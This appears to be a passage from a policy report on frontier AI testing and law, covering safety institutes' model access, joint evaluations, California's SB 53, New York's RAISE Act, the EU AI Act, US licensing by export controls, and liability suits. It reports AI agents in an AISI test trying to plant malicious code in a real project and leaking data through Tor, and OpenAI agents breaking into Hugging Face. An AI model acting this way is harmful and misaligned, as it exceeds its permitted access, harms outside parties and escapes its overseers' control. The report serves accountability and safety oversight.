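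The center's testing of GPT-5.5 was broader than AISI's in that it covered biology as well as hacking. The center received the same two kinds of model version as AISI. In the hands-on cyber work, its experts used the launch version and switched to the more compliant one whenever the model refused.

The US institute's leadership has been unsettled. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Transformer reported that the next director would be Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had reportedly been chosen for the post, but the Commerce Department changed its mind during his onboarding. Burns knew how companies train frontier models because he had worked for them, but that would also have made some people doubt his independence. Every institute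 that hires testers faces this trade-off between expertise and independence, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that make them.

CAISI's legal authority hasn't grown, but the rest of the US government has become much more forceful. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer telling the House of Lords that in June 2026 the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from its Mythos and Fable models. There is little sign that the government's ability to evaluate models has grown along with its ability to stop them.

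### Seventeen days without access

In the same debate, a British minister boasted that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations that had both models before release. AISI kept that early access for about three more months. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and opposition MPs pressed Burnham about it. On 24 September Politico reported the likely reason, which according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri was that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

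AISI regained access after 17 days, and on 12 October the British government confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, so a model could go through outside testing and reach the public during a 17-day gap without AISI seeing it.

AISI's access to models depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as events in September showed, of the US government. The usual proposed remedy is a law giving AISI a right of access, but a British statute can't easily make a Californian company send an unreleased model abroad when the White House has asked it not to. Parliament could keep the model off the British market until AISI had tested it, but a company might accept a few weeks without British customers. The threat would be more effective if several countries made it together. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work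 on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less reliant on early access. They suggest it could help define what British firms must do to qualify as AI assessors, especially for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify them. They also suggest it could lead research on verifying companies' claims and tracing what AI agents have done, but warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

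AISI can do this useful work without anyone's permission. It can also test models after release, including open models that anyone can download. But testing after release can only find dangers that people already have access to. For the most capable closed models, none of this work replaces a few days of testing before release.

### Other institutes

Only one of the main bodies has real legal power over developers.

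| Body | Where it sits | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None of its own |
| European AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | A government agency for information technology | None |
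| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | A state-funded electronics research institute | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks | None |

The European AI Office is a regulator that also evaluates models, whereas the others are laboratories or coordinating bodies. It has the right of access that AISI lacks, but it has been testing models for less time and has to recruit the same scarce specialists on European civil service terms.

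The Asian institutes concentrate on problems that British and American testers tend to neglect. Singapore has led work on how well safeguards work in different languages, and Japan's institute writes practical guides to safety testing for Japanese industry. South Korea's institute opened in late 2024. France created its institute in 2025 by coordinating existing public bodies instead of founding a new laboratory. Canada and Australia also have institutes.

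China's counterpart is an association that appeared in February 2025, during the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs its own tests of frontier models. The association serves mainly as a point of contact for foreign governments and has no central testing staff comparable to AISI's. It is outside the international network, so China, which makes the strongest open models, takes no part in the network's joint tests.

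### The network and its joint tests

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. In late 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as CAISI had. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since the members mostly compare methods. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists another meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

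The institutes have run joint tests to see whether different laboratories would get the same results from the same model. In the first, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results. A second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. Safeguards worked less well in some languages than in others, and AI judges sometimes disagreed with human judges about whether an answer was harmful. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, with tasks on leaking private information, fraud and hacking. The participants treated it mainly as a study of how to run such tests and put less weight on the scores.

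A simple example shows how two careful laboratories can disagree. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 30% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt reports 30%. A laboratory that allows five, and counts any success, reports

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 83%

Both are right, but a newspaper would report that one government found the model mediocre and another found it very capable. Differences in token limits, tools and prompt wording have similar effects and are harder to notice.

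This matters for any plan in which countries accept one another's results. Developers would much rather take one test than ten, and smaller institutes can't repeat everything AISI does. Before those institutes can rely on AISI's results, they all have to agree on test settings. Shared software helps, and several institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing program. But institutes that use the same software can make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

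### Staff, secrecy and AISI's own accident

AISI pays less than the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing excellent technical people into government anyway, but they can leave for much higher salaries. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak also moved into the industry later, as a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister.

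Some movement of staff between AI companies and safety institutes is healthy, because a tester who has trained frontier models knows where to look for problems. It becomes harmful when testers start to treat the company they are testing as their next employer. Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors would help, though they would also make hiring harder. Higher pay would solve more of the problem, at a cost that is small for a government.

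Secrecy is harder to fix because some of it is justified. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would help anyone who wants to build one. But secrecy also hides weak work. The public version of CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's system card, is a few sentences long and contains no scores, so outside scientists can't tell how thorough the tests were. Elected politicians could read more than the public does if the institutes cooperate. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

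AISI was much more open about its own worst failure, the test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the staff quickly found the agent's submission and shut down every run within an hour. Agents had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. One of those 10 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Mythos 5.

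AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both of which were normal practice for finding out the most a model can do. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. General network monitoring flagged the behavior three days after it began. A volunteer, rather than a technical barrier, kept the malicious code out of the project.

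A government tester works with versions of a model that the public never gets, so its mistakes can be worse than an ordinary user's. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. It is also checking past tests for behavior it may have missed, and it plans to have METR independently review the incident. METR will again be examining an organization that can decide what METR sees, and the scope of the review was still under discussion when AISI published its account.

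## Laws that require testing and disclosure

Before August 2025, no frontier developer in the United States or Europe was legally required to publish a safety policy or report a dangerous incident. Three laws have since made some of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory. These laws require much more disclosure than testing.

### California, New York and the European Union

California became the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they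 must publish a summary of the risks they found and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a weapon of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

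SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. One other kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt. This is when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is debatable whether SB 53 required a report.

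New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's, with a few important differences. The main one is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules as well as enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could therefore make vague duties more specific without a new statute.

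The EU's AI Act has the broadest reach. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these requirements. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

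The Code is the only one of these texts that calls for outside testing. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are few qualified evaluators.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
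|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Closely follows California | Makers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Similar documents, plus disclosures filed with the state | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary, with full versions for the AI Office |
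| Outside evaluation | Not required, but the developer must disclose any | Not required | Required by the Code, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
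| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026, older models by August 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but it did not propose delaying the duties in the table.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A large developer could treat a California fine as a minor expense, but an official finding that it broke its own safety promises might do more damage by driving away customers and staff.

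### Washington's voluntary framework

The US has no federal statute of this kind. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it.

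On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. A company running a public chatbot can't easily check its users' citizenship, so such a ban comes close to banning the product for everyone. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Meanwhile, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS.

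A Lawfare analysis published in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view in June. A licensing system needs an official who can refuse permission and a penalty for proceeding without it. After June, developers had good reason to believe that both existed, so they no longer felt free to decline when the government asked to see a model.

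This system has no published standard. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government is relying on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and is giving the company concerned no due process. The June orders may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell, and developers can't prepare for a test without knowing what they need to do to pass.

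In September the White House also obtained promises from the companies. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on the 29th. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
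2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The reports go to the company's own board, so a bad one could stay inside the company. Still, the accord publicly commits Meta and xAI to outside auditing, and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

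### Who may stop a model, and on what proof

Congress has several proposals to choose from, and they differ most on this point.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a longer draft, which covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and required them to report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organizations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that these would judge whether each very large developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. SB 53 requires a framework but does not require anyone to find it adequate.

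Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. To then block the model, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent and catastrophic.

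Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. That seems right, since the Commerce Department had acted in June without going to a judge.

Six weeks later, Dario Amodei asked for much tougher rules. He said government should be able to block releases, internal use and training runs that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would have to assess each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test it, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants developers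 to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and he wants limits on how fast the whole industry advances. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers to base those limits on capability thresholds rather than caps on computing power, because thresholds reward developers for improving safety.

Anthropic has started to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, and it has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests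 for everyone.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would go further on self-improving AI. It would ban such systems until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

| | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Federal practice since June 2026 | Commerce Department, through export controls | No published standard |
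| EU AI Act | European Commission, which can have a model withdrawn | That this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, who judge the developer's framework | Whether the framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A judge, at the government's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
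| Amodei's November outline | Government, under a defined procedure | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Khanna's bill | Congress, in advance | Nothing about the particular model; the ban lasts until safeguards exist |

The word "imminent" in the leaked bill does a lot of work. Suppose that delaying a model costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (both numbers are invented). Delay is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the catastrophe, p, satisfies

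p × $1 trillion > $1 billion, so p > 1/1,000

If a judge took "imminent risk" to mean a risk that would more likely than not cause the catastrophe, p would have to be above one half, which is 500 times higher. Test results could almost never meet that standard. Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial justified stronger safeguards, but it did not come close to showing that an attack was about to happen.

An "unacceptable risk" standard avoids this problem, but Amodei's outline doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable. An official could use such a loose standard to justify delaying any model or to let every model through. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would help companies appeal a bad decision, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

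None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's published November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The worry is that a leading company will ask for rules that it can afford and its challengers can't. This fits the November plan poorly, since a power to stop training runs would fall hardest on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. It better fits the October bill, a draft that Anthropic circulated privately. The bill would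 have let developers pay their own evaluators, limited the government's power to intervene and overridden some state laws.

The James Madison Institute worries instead that government could capture the companies. If a company needs an administration's approval before it can earn money from a model, the administration could demand concessions, such as changes to the model's answers about politics. This serious danger is a better argument against the existing secret system than against a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal.

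Small companies object that compliance costs them proportionally more than it costs large ones. The investment firm a16z, in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, wants federal law to protect the startups it calls Little Tech. The firm invests in such startups, but the difference in cost is real. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold mostly addresses the problem. EU law has no revenue threshold, so a small company that trained a large enough model would face the full duties.

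The opposite problem may be worse, since some dangerous models could escape the rules entirely. Researchers estimate the computing operations used in training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was then among the best open models, yet its training used a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Tech Policy Press calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk", and notes that developers can also add abilities after the main training run with very little additional computing power. Regulators could keep the thresholds, because computing power is easy to measure before training, and add the authority to include a model that tests show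 to be dangerous.

Companies reasonably want one national rule, since a model usually goes on sale in every state at once and fifty different testing regimes would waste effort. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the two main state laws on frontier AI are now very similar.

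The main difficulty with replacing state laws with a federal one is timing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it specified the override of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress enacted such a plan, it could remove the only binding American rules years before their replacement worked. Amodei now says that a federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, and that after the backlash the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

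Companies can also treat disclosure laws as a box-ticking exercise. Under SB 53, a company can publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and break no rule. It can also weaken a strong framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The law does penalize companies for ignoring their frameworks or making false statements about the risks, which is useful because voluntary promises carry no such penalties. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would go further because they could find a framework inadequate, but like METR now, they would have no agreed standard to apply.

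Models with downloadable weights are the hardest for any law on releases to control. A developer that keeps its weights private can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies people have downloaded. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw such a model, but the order wouldn't affect those copies. Some of the strongest open models also come from Chinese developers, which American legislators can't easily regulate. They could forbid American businesses to use those models, but a ban wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

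So a law that restricts releases can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Holding back a closed model gives defenders a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

Open models that a legislature can regulate have to be tested before publication, and more strictly than closed models. Testers should assume that an attacker will retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. A law could also require developers to offer a model through their own servers for a while before they publish its weights, so that they can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. This would annoy researchers who rely on open models, and it would not bind developers in other countries. The requirement seems reasonable for the few models that are close to a dangerous threshold, but not for the thousands that aren't.

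### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

To enforce SB 53's framework rules, the state has to compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised. But a liability claim based on foreseeable harm can succeed even if OpenAI kept every promise, because the court can ask what a careful developer would have done. Such a claim can also cover harm far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The state could sue when agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, whether or not legislators had predicted this in 2025.

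Plaintiffs can also use lawsuits to get evidence that no disclosure law would have made a company publish. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. A plaintiff can ask a court to order the release of such emails, which matter a great deal in deciding what the company could have foreseen.

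OpenAI also faces a private class action. The plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated California's computer-crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Another California statute, AB 316, supports that argument by barring developers from claiming that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Without such a rule, a company would have an incentive to give its agents more freedom and watch them less.

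The threat of damages should make developers more careful about accidents on the scale of the break-in, but it works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. For society, it is worth up to $10 billion a year. But a company can't pay more than it has, so what the safeguard is worth to the company is

p × min(L, W)

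where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the damage and W is everything the company owns. If W is $500 billion, the company gains only $500 million a year from the safeguard, one-twentieth of its value to everyone else. A court can't correct this afterwards, and in the worst cases there may be nobody left to sue or to pay.

For that reason, both approaches are needed. Rules that apply before a release or a training run are the only legal protection against a disaster too large to compensate, while lawsuits deal with failures that nobody thought to write a rule about. According to Parekh, Amodei agrees that complying with regulation shouldn't shield AI companies from liability. If it did, a company that had filed the right documents would have little reason to look for dangers that the documents left out.
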